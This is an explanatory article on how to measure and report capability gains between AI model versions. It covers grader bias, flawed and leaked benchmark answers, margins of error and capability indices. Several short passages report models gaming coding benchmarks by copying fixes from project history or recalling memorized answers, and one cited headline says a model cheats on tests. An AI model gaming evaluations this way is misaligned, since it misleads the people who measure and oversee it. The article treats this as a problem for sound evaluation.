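All five shifts were larger than chance could plausibly explain, even after correcting for testing several pairs. If a lab had used Sonnet 4.5 to mark an old model's essays and Sonnet 4.6 to mark equally good essays by a new model, it would have found a loss of 133 points. If it had used the two Nova models as markers instead, it would have found a gain of 125 points.

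Checking a grader's agreement with people, as OpenAI did for o1, may not reveal this problem. The 12 graders all had similar correlations with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks differed by up to 219 points. Correlation measures whether two graders put essays in a similar order, and a grader can get the order right while marking everything too harshly. Averaging several marks from the same grader doesn't remove the bias, because it affects every mark.

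Using one grader for both models removes a constant bias, but Sunkavalli found signs that the bias sometimes varies with the quality of the work. On two of the four English essay sets, the graders were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, which would make a gain between versions look smaller than it was. The pattern was absent from a third set and reversed in the fourth. The study covers only essays and models on a single hosting platform, where the provider may have changed the surrounding software along with the model. A lab therefore couldn't use its figures to correct scores on biology answers, but they do show that updating a grader can shift scores by as much as many published gains.

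A scoring rule can have a similar effect even when the grader stays the same. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, long answers tend to earn more marks, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points with the adjustment (55.0 against 51.4) and by 1.2 without it (52.1 against 50.9). About two thirds of the reported gain therefore comes from credit for writing shorter answers. The adjustment is reasonable, since a model could otherwise raise its score by padding its answers, but it has to be the same for both models.

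The virology test from the o1 card has also changed. Each question in that card had one right answer, but in the August card a model must pick all the true statements, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. With five statements, a model that guesses has a 20% chance of being right under the old rule and about 3% under the new one. Subtracting o1's 59% from a recent score would therefore tend to understate the progress since o1, even if the laboratory scenarios were identical.

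### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Even when both models answer the same questions, flaws in the questions can change the measured gain. The best-documented cases are two coding benchmarks in which a model must fix a bug or add a missing feature in a real open-source project, working from a description. Hidden tests then check whether the change works.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks. OpenAI created it in 2024 from an older benchmark, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and filtered out the defective ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in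 59.4% of the audited tasks.

Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A model could write a correct solution and still fail because it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

Flaws like these hide gains. If a share *f* of the tasks are impossible to pass and a model solves a share *a* of the others, its score is

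S = (1 − f) × a

and every gain shrinks by the factor 1 − f. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to pass, a model that solved every other task would score 84%, so the best models were close to the practical maximum while they still appeared to have 19 points to go. The 59.4% itself applies only to tasks that o3 had struggled with. For the same reason, the audit couldn't reveal how many of the easier tasks had tests that were too lax.

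OpenAI also found contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the solution, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to test what they had memorized. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini received only a task's identifier and recited details of the fix, including the line numbers.

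Contamination usually inflates a gain between versions, because a newer model has generally trained on more recent text and is more likely to have seen the answers. It can also hide a gain if the older model saw more of them. On SWE-bench Verified, models that had memorized a project's history could also pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model recalled in its chain of thought roughly when the project had introduced it. The audit doesn't show how many points each model gained from memorization, so nobody can subtract them from the scores.

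OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, using an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found somewhat fewer problems, with 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

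SWE-bench Pro can make gains look too small or too large. Strict tests and missing requirements hide gains, as on the older benchmark. But some tests are too lax and pass incomplete fixes, which the engineers identified as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Lax tests probably help a weaker model more, because it writes more incomplete fixes, so the gap between it and a stronger model looks too small. If the newer model has learned to do just enough to pass, its gain looks too large. The top score of 80.3% suggests that models passed some of the broken tasks, because a model that failed them all could score no more than about 73%, even by the lower count of broken tasks.

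Access to tools made the results even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor also found that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. Since its score fell by only about 14 points, it could evidently solve many of those tasks without help. Still, a lab that tested the old model with restrictions and the new one without them could add about 14 points to the measured gain.

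### Corrected questions and saturated tests

In mathematics, the main fault was in the problems themselves. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking stayed similar but scores rose across the board, as one would expect if many of the errors had led Epoch to mark right answers wrong.

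On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5's score rose from 35% to 73%, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026), a newsletter. Corrections to the test probably explain most of the increase, but perhaps not all. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in that tier and removed 7, leaving 43. Even if GPT-5.5 had newly solved all 12 and lost none of its earlier successes, it would have scored only about 70%. Chance or some other difference between the runs may explain the rest.

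Errors in the original FrontierMath hid gains between models that were both tested on it. Comparing scores from different versions of the test can instead exaggerate gains. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, scored 88% on the hardest tier of the corrected version. It leads GPT-5.5 by 15 points when both are scored on the corrected problems, but the lead would appear to be 53 points if GPT-5.5's old score were used.

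Saturation can hide gains even when every question is sound. Astra's successor can improve on its best ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter by at most 0.1 points, however capable it is. It could still gain 37 points with the Standard harness, so the more restrictive harness now separates strong models better. The less restrictive harness was better at separating weaker models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% with the official harness, which is so close to zero that comparing it with a slightly worse predecessor would show little.

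### Running the old model again

A lab can fix most mismatches by rerunning the old model under the new conditions. This measures the second bracket in the equation at the start, so the lab can separate it from the gain. In the FrontierMath example, rerunning GPT-5.5 showed that 38 of the 53 points came from the new version of the test and the new run. Epoch also reran other models, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* includes its announcement of new scores for a selection of notable ones. OpenAI also reports results for earlier models in the tables of its August card, and warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

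Rerunning a test can be expensive. One full run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the harness and the effort level. Rerunning also doesn't remove contamination, since a model that has memorized the answers can still reproduce them. To avoid contamination, a lab needs questions that neither model has seen.

Sometimes the old model is no longer available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study, when the provider classed it as a legacy model, and so has no English marks from it. A developer that has saved an old model can still run it, but outside testers depend on the developer for access unless they can download the model.

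If only the grader or the answer key has changed, a lab that kept the old model's answers can mark them again alongside the new model's, without running the old model. If the old grader is still running, Sunkavalli suggests having both graders mark a fixed set of essays at regular intervals. In his data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Adjusting each grader to human marks on 100 essays reduced the false drop of 133 points to almost nothing on average.

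Changes to the harness, the tools or the effort are harder to correct for, because the old model would have given different answers under the new conditions. A lab can instead run the new model under the old conditions, if it still has the old harness and questions. This measures the gain on the old test fairly, but the answers may have leaked since then, and the old harness may limit the new model's performance.

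The last resort is a third model that has run under both conditions. The lab assumes that the change affected the retired model as much as it affected this bridge model:

estimated S(old, c₂) = S(old, c₁) + [S(bridge, c₂) − S(bridge, c₁)]

This assumption is weak. The richer ARC-AGI-3 harness added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra, although on different sets of games, and a model that can barely play might gain almost nothing from it. The estimate is most useful when the bridge model is close to the retired model in ability and comes from the same developer. Without such a model, the lab should report both scores with their test conditions and not calculate the difference.

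## Calculating the difference and its margin of error

When two models take the same test under the same conditions, the gain is the newer model's score minus the older one's. A gain reported as a percentage can be misread, because it could mean percentage points or a relative increase. For example, OpenAI reports that o1 scored 59% in virology, an "uplift of 18%" over GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 41% if the 18% means percentage points, but 50% if it means a relative increase, because 50 × 1.18 = 59.

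OpenAI's other results show that it reports uplift in percentage points. Its deep research system scored 62% on the same questions, with an uplift of 21% over GPT-4o. Both statements put GPT-4o at 41% if the uplifts are in points, but at 50% and 51% if they are relative rises. The results on BioLP-Bench, the test about laboratory protocols, fit only if the uplifts are in points. OpenAI gives 36% for o1-preview and 33% for the lower-scoring o1 model, with uplifts of 13–16%. The scores are 3 points apart and so are the uplifts, which puts GPT-4o at about 20%. Relative rises to those scores from a baseline near 30% would have been about 20% and 10%.

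### Four ways to state one gain

Suppose the old model gets a share *p* of the questions right and the new one a share *q*. A lab could report the difference in percentage points, *q* − *p*, the relative rise in right answers, (*q* − *p*)/*p*, or the relative reduction in errors, (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). It could also report the odds ratio, [*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)], which compares the two models' right answers per wrong answer.

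| Scores | Points | Relative rise | Reduction in errors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% to 59% | 18 | 44% | 31% | 2.1 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 100% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1% | 50% | 2.0 |

The first row is the virology result, and the other two are invented. The invented rows show the same gain in points, although one model doubled its successes and the other halved its failures.

A relative rise looks large when the old score is low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a score of 15.5% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, up from 9.9% for the previous version. That is a 57% rise, but the new score is still low. On multiple-choice tests, guessing makes a relative rise look smaller. If each virology question had five options, a model that knew nothing would score about 20%. Measured from that level, o1's score (39 points) would be 86% higher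 than GPT-4o's (21 points), compared with 44% higher using the raw scores.

Percentage changes in errors have the same weakness at the top of the scale. Opus 4.8 scored 93.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and its predecessor scored 94.2%. Errors rose by about 10%, although the score fell by only 0.6 points. Faulty questions also distort this measure. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its apparent errors but may have no real errors left.

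The odds ratio is useful to statisticians because it treats scores near 0% and scores near 100% the same way, but people often misread it as a ratio of probabilities. o1 gives 1.44 times as many right answers as GPT-4o, not twice as many, even though the odds ratio is 2.1.

It is simplest to publish both scores and the difference in points. A reader can then calculate the other three.

### The margin of error

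Two equally able models will rarely get the same score, because one will happen to suit the questions better or have more luck with its answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate how large these chance differences tend to be. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, uses methods from the statistics of experiments and treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The goal is to estimate how the models would compare on the whole pool.

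The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For *n* separate questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and for the difference between two independent scores it is

SE(difference) = √( SE(new)² + SE(old)² )

With 350 questions and a score of 59%, the first formula gives a standard error of √(0.59 × 0.41 / 350), or 2.63 points. GPT-4o's 41% gives the same result. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2.63² + 2.63²) = 3.72 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, ±7.3 points, so the gain in virology is 18 points with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 25.3. Chance can't plausibly explain a gain that large, but the true gain could be several points higher or lower.

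Some of the other gains in the o1 card are much less certain. When a lab reports only the gain, a reader can calculate the worst-case margin, which is about 139/√n points for n questions and occurs when both scores are near 50%. OpenAI reports a 20-point gain on 222 nuclear engineering questions, so the worst-case margin is ±9 points. The gain of at least 11 points on laboratory know-how comes from 50 questions, and its margin could be as wide as ±20. The 8-point gain on 108 questions about faulty protocols is similarly unclear, with a worst-case margin of ±13.

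The common shortcut of checking whether the two scores' intervals overlap is too strict. Each virology score has a margin of ±5.2 points, so the intervals would overlap for any gain below 10.4 points, but a gain of 9 would already exceed the ±7.3 margin on the difference.

The margin of error covers only random variation, not differences in how the two versions were tested, such as a different harness, a harsher grader or leaked answers. Such differences can produce a large apparent gain with a very small margin of error.

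### Comparing the models question by question

The formula for independent scores ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. If a question is easy for one model it is usually easy for the other, so a lucky selection of questions raises both scores and partly cancels in the subtraction. To take advantage of this, Miller subtracts the two models' marks on each question and then averages the results, which gives a paired difference. Its standard error is

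SE(paired) = √( Var(d) / n )

where *d* is the new model's mark minus the old model's on one question, and Var(d) is the variance of these differences. With right-or-wrong marking, *d* is zero whenever the models agree. If the new model alone is right on *b* questions and the old one alone on *c*, the gain is (b − c)/n, and the standard error is very nearly

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

OpenAI doesn't give *b* and *c* for the virology test, so the counts below are invented. In every row, the new model gets 207 of the 350 questions right and the old model gets 144, a gain of 18 percentage points.

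| How the answers overlap | Both right | Only new right | Only old right | Neither right | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 85 | 122 | 59 | 84 | ±7.3 |
| Moderate overlap | 120 | 87 | 24 | 119 | ±5.6 |
| New model repeats every success of the old | 144 | 63 | 0 | 143 | ±4.0 |

The margin shrinks because the models disagree on fewer questions, and chance can affect the difference only where they disagree. The first row matches the formula for independent scores. In the second, the correlation between the two models' marks is about 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical marks. When the two scores have similar standard errors, a correlation of ρ multiplies the margin by √(1 − ρ). Miller encourages labs to publish the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error. If a lab gives only the correlation and each score's standard error,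 readers can still work out the paired margin.

The paired formula becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. In the US and UK institutes' tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges and the best reference model solved 14, all of which o1 also solved. So *b* is 4 and *c* is 0. The gain of 10 points is within the ±21 margin from the formula for independent scores, but just exceeds the ±9 margin from the paired one. If the two models were equally good, though, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and four tosses land the same way 12.5% of the time, so this result isn't strong evidence that o1 is better.

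The benefit of pairing can be modest in practice. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models. He tested it on real answers from six small, openly available models to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. But with or without pairing, 5 of the 15 differences between models were larger than chance would explain.

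### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence, but questions are often related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Similarly, MGSM consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

Miller's solution is to add up the results within each group before measuring how much they vary. For each group, let T be the sum of (d − average d) over its questions. Then

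SE(paired, grouped) = √( sum of T² over all groups ) / n

This gives about the same answer as before if the differences within a group are unrelated, but counts each group as one observation if they always rise and fall together. Miller calculated standard errors for single models' scores on the real tests. Allowing for groups made them about three times as large on DROP, almost twice as large on MGSM, and only 10% larger on RACE-H.

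Suppose the 350 virology questions came in 70 sets of five, with each set about one experiment, and a model always got all five questions in a set right or all five wrong. The test would then contain only 70 independent pieces of evidence. The margin for independent scores would grow from ±7.3 to ±16.3, and o1's 18-point gain would only just exceed it.

Analysts who use standard statistical software can also easily overstate the margin of error. Mandujano Reyes first specified which subject each MMLU-Pro question belonged to, but not that all six models had answered the same questions. The standard error of a difference stayed near its unpaired size, 1.57 points. It fell to 1.30 when he added the missing information.

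### Repeated runs and best-of-*k* scores

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a lab runs the test *K* times and averages the marks on each question, the variance of the score is

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between runs on the same question. More runs reduce only the W term. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs instead of one reduce the total variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. It is therefore a mistake to treat 25 runs of 198 questions as 4,950 independent answers.

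Miller also warns against lowering the model's "temperature" setting to make its answers less random. A model that was right 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another may then always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs give more consistent results, but scores vary more between questions. In one of his examples, the variance between questions triples.

The same formulas give the smallest gain that a test can reliably detect, which Miller defines as the gain it would detect 80% of the time if the gain were real. In his example with 198 questions, that gain is 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 points with ten runs per model. Detecting a 3-point gain 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions, even with no variation between runs.

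This calculation treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, although nobody drew them at random. That suits a claim about the larger pool. For a claim about these particular questions, only the variation between runs matters, and repeating the test can make the margin as small as anyone likes. For example, Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, while Opus 4.7 scored 69.3% under similar settings. The contest has only six problems, and Anthropic averaged ten attempts at each. If both models had ten attempts per problem, variation between attempts could account for at most about 12 points of the difference, so the newer model is better at these six problems. Six problems are far too few for a claim about olympiad mathematics in general, where the worst-case margin is around ±40 points.

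Question selection can also bias the measured gain, and the margin of error does not correct for this. If a test includes only questions that the old model got wrong, that model's score starts at zero, and even an equally good new model will appear to have improved.

When a lab counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, the size of the gain depends on *k*, even if both models get the same number of attempts. A gain in "best of 12" therefore doesn't measure how much more reliable the new model is. If an old model succeeds on 10% of attempts and a new one on 20%, with every task equally hard, the gain is 10 points with one attempt, 21 points with 12 attempts and less than 1 point with 50, because by then both models solve almost every task.

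On Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in office and business software, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Over three runs of all the tasks, Anthropic's percentages work out to 192 successes for Opus 4.7 and 194 for Opus 4.8. The newer model solved 73 tasks at least once, compared with 72, which is a tiny gain for someone who needs one good result. But it solved only 52 on all three runs, compared with 57, which is a loss for someone who needs the model to work every time. All these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

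### From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The summary table in its system card gives scores for both versions without margins of error, though other parts of the card give margins for some tests. The table below adds a cautious margin to eight of the comparisons, using the formula for independent scores and assuming that repeated runs removed no noise.

| Test | Questions or tasks | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change | Cautious margin |
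|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 94.2% | 93.6% | −0.6 | ±4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 46.9% | 49.8% | +2.9 | ±2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 54.7% | 57.9% | +3.2 | ±2.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 82.8% | 83.4% | +0.6 | ±5.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 87.6% | 88.6% | +1.0 | ±4.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 64.3% | 69.2% | +4.9 | ±4.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 80.5% | 84.4% | +3.9 | ±6.1 |
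| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 66.1% | 74.6% | +8.5 | ±13.4 |

Three of the eight changes narrowly exceed their margins of error. Two are on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and the third is on SWE-bench Pro. The largest gain in the table, 8.5 points on Terminal-Bench, doesn't exceed its margin because it was measured on only 89 tasks.

Anthropic has the marks for each question and could use them to calculate narrower margins. If the two versions' marks had a correlation of 0.5, every margin would shrink by about 30%. The same three gains would then exceed their margins by more, and the other five changes would still fall within theirs. The correlation may well be higher for two versions of one model, and the gains on SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench could then also exceed their margins. Groups of related tasks, such as several from one software project,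 could widen the margins again.

The fall on GPQA Diamond is almost certainly not evidence that Opus 4.8 is worse at science than Opus 4.7, because even with a correlation of 0.8 the margin of error on the difference would be about ±2 points. It isn't clear that Opus 4.8 is worse even on these particular 198 questions. Its score is an average over 25 runs, and if Opus 4.7's is too, variation between runs could produce a difference of up to about 0.9 points.

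It helps to settle the baseline before doing any statistics. On OSWorld-Verified, in which a model operates a computer with mouse and keyboard, Anthropic fixed a fault in its zoom tool and raised the limit on output per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested its earlier models and found that it had been underreporting their scores. Opus 4.7's corrected score is 82.8%, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.6 points higher. The gain would have looked larger against the old, lower score, but the additional points would have come from the changes to the test setup.

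Where Anthropic publishes margins of error for two scores, a reader can calculate the margin for the difference by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. On DeepSearchQA, a test of difficult web research, Opus 4.7 scored 89.4% ± 1.8 and Opus 4.8 scored 93.1% ± 1.4. The gain is 3.7 points ± 2.3, which chance alone would not easily explain.

### Selective reporting

A 95% margin still gives a false alarm in one comparison out of 20. If a lab compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will show a "significant" rise, and about ten will show some rise. If each test is like the 350-question virology set and the lab publishes only its five best results, the average published gain will be about 4.5 points, although the new model is no better.

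When there are many comparisons, the standard precaution is to require stronger evidence for each one. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of comparisons. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, which gives six pairs to compare. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the runs without the correction and in 4% with it.

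On the real MMLU-Pro data, the correction reduced the number of distinguishable pairs from five to three. One of those three fell just short when Mandujano Reyes used another valid method, because the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 0.34%, and the limit was 0.33%. Most of the claims implied by ranking the six models by their raw scores would therefore have been unsupported. He recommends running a single overall test of whether the models differ at all before comparing any pairs.

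The Opus 4.8 summary table contains 20 comparisons with Opus 4.7, so the Bonferroni correction requires a change of about three standard errors instead of two. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam with tools meets this threshold (3.2 standard errors), while the gains without tools (2.9) and on SWE-bench Pro (2.8) fall just below it.

Many small gains can together be good evidence of a general improvement, even if none is convincing by itself. The correction guards against false alarms on individual tests but ignores the overall pattern, so the fact that only one gain passed it doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 improved on only one test. Of the 20 results, 19 rose. Some of them overlap, since the table includes four kinds of SWE-bench and several tests with and without tools, but counting each family of tests once still leaves 12 rises out of 13. If rises and falls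 were equally likely, that would happen about once in 600 times.

This argument holds only if the lab didn't choose the tests based on their results. The only fall in the summary table is on GPQA Diamond, but other falls appear later in the card. On CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, the score fell from 81.3% to 80.5% without tools and from 90.1% to 89.9% with them. Anthropic explains that such tests are close to saturation, and its summary table includes a newer chart test on which Opus 4.8 improved. The explanation is reasonable, although the table still includes GPQA Diamond, where scores are higher than on CharXiv Reasoning. With 1,000 questions, both CharXiv falls are well within what chance could produce.

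The fall on Vending-Bench 2 is much larger. In this simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At maximum effort, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At high effort, the balances were $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic reports these results without a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is luck. The summary table doesn't show the drop, though a customer who wants a model to run a business for months should know about it.

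Including these falls doesn't change the general pattern, because the body of the card also contains more than ten further rises. In its release announcement, Anthropic fairly described Opus 4.8 as "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor". It also wrote of "improvements across benchmarks", which is fair as a generalization but could lead a reader to expect no falls.

A lab can prevent most of these doubts by choosing its tests before it sees the new model's results and publishing all the results, including any drops in score. When it retires a test, the lab can run it one last time on both models and explain the decision.

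### What a report should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), reports on these tests often don't contain enough information for outsiders to judge their quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, and can serve as a checklist for labs writing reports or readers grading them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to grade three model reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. The paper notes that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as the national AI safety institutes, but argues that public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

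For a gain between versions, an outsider needs at least the following to check the claim:

- the exact version of each model, with its date and whether it had safety training
- the number and type of questions, who wrote them, and whether they come in groups
- the harness, tools, reasoning effort, number of runs and grader for each model
- both scores, the difference in points and its margin, with the method of calculation
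- the number of questions that only the new model got right and the number that only the old one did
- the other tests in the same area, including those on which the score fell

A lab can do all of this without publishing dangerous questions. The two counts in the fifth item contain no information about virology, but they are enough to calculate the paired margin of error when each question is marked once, as right or wrong, and the questions are independent.

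OpenAI's sentence about o1 gives one score, one difference and the name of the older model. A better version, using only facts that OpenAI published or that follow from them, would be:

A near-final version of o1 with safety training scored 59% on 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio about troubleshooting virology experiments, while GPT-4o scored 41%. The gain is 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of ±7.3 points if we treat the two scores as independent and the questions as unrelated. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't measure how much o1 helps a person.

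For outsiders to be able to judge the result, as STREAM intends, OpenAI would have to add the date of the GPT-4o version, the test settings, the number of runs and any grouping of the questions. It should also give the pre-mitigation o1's score, since refusals could have lowered the 59%.

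## Measuring progress across many releases

A carefully measured gain covers one step between two models on one test. Few tests stay useful long enough to compare a long series of models. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Labs then move to a harder test, and models released before and after the switch may not have scores on the same test.

Early models would all score close to zero on a very hard test, so it couldn't measure the progress between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a scale that joins many tests together. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

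### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number for general ability, which Epoch AI calculates from scores on 41 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of them. When Ho and colleagues described the method, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

They assume that a model's score depends on the distance between its ability and the test's difficulty:

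score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. If the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability.

Two tests can be put on the same scale if some models have scores on both. Suppose an old model scores 50% on test A, a middle model scores 88% on A and 50% on B, and a new model scores 88% on B. If both tests have a steepness of 1 and A's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's ability is 0 and the middle model's is 2, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Test B's difficulty must also be 2, because the middle model scores 50% on it, and this puts the new model's ability at 4. The old and new models are therefore 4 units apart, although they have no test in common.

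Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues start with every ability and difficulty at zero. A computer then adjusts them all at once, along with the steepness of each test, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is, so both have to be chosen. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions unchanged. The public index assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A point is therefore one twentieth of the distance between those two models.

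### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. That is 17 points in 13 months:

17 ÷ 13 × 12 ≈ 16 points a year

Using data to December 2025, Epoch estimated that frontier scores had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024. In a later analysis, it estimated 14 points a year since September 2024. At those rates, scores would rise 15 or 16 points in 13 months, so Astra is only a point or two ahead of the trend.

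That isn't enough to show that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues estimated the trend at 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, or very roughly 11 to 16 points a year on the public scale. Also, the 150 is GPT-5's score at medium effort, so if Epoch tested Astra at a higher setting, some of the 17 points may come from the difference in effort.

A point has no meaning outside the index, and Epoch AI describes an index value as "an abstract number". A model at 160 isn't 7% more capable than one at 150. To make the numbers concrete, Epoch publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at each index value. The same rise in ability raises a model's score roughly five times as much on a test where it scores about 50% as on one where it scores about 95%.

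The index assumes that equal steps represent equal gains in ability. If the formula holds, the gain in ability between two models is the logarithm of their odds ratio on a test, divided by the test's steepness. A rise from 1% to 2% on a test therefore counts as much as a rise from 98% to 99%. This convention is reasonable, but another formula would space the models differently. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of such scales, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

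Old scores also change, because Epoch estimates test difficulties and model abilities together. A new result can shift the estimated difficulty of a test and, with it, the estimated ability of every model that took the test. Difficulty estimates are least settled for the newest tests, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The changes are usually small (Epoch's value for o1 was 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one), but anyone calculating a gain should take both values from the same edition.

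### Time horizons

METR's scale uses difficulty that people can measure directly. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt it and records how often the model succeeds. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then fits a curve of success against task length:

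P(success) = σ( β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the same S-curve as Epoch's, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

A model with a five-hour time horizon fails half the tasks that take a person five hours. It may finish such a task in minutes, and it can't necessarily work alone for five hours. METR's 80% horizon, which is shorter, is more useful to someone who needs a more reliable model.

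Because the curve uses logarithms, METR describes progress in doublings:

number of doublings = log₂( h_new / h_old )

METR's table of January 2026 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in the nine months between their releases, or one every 3.7 months. In the same publication, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are about four months.

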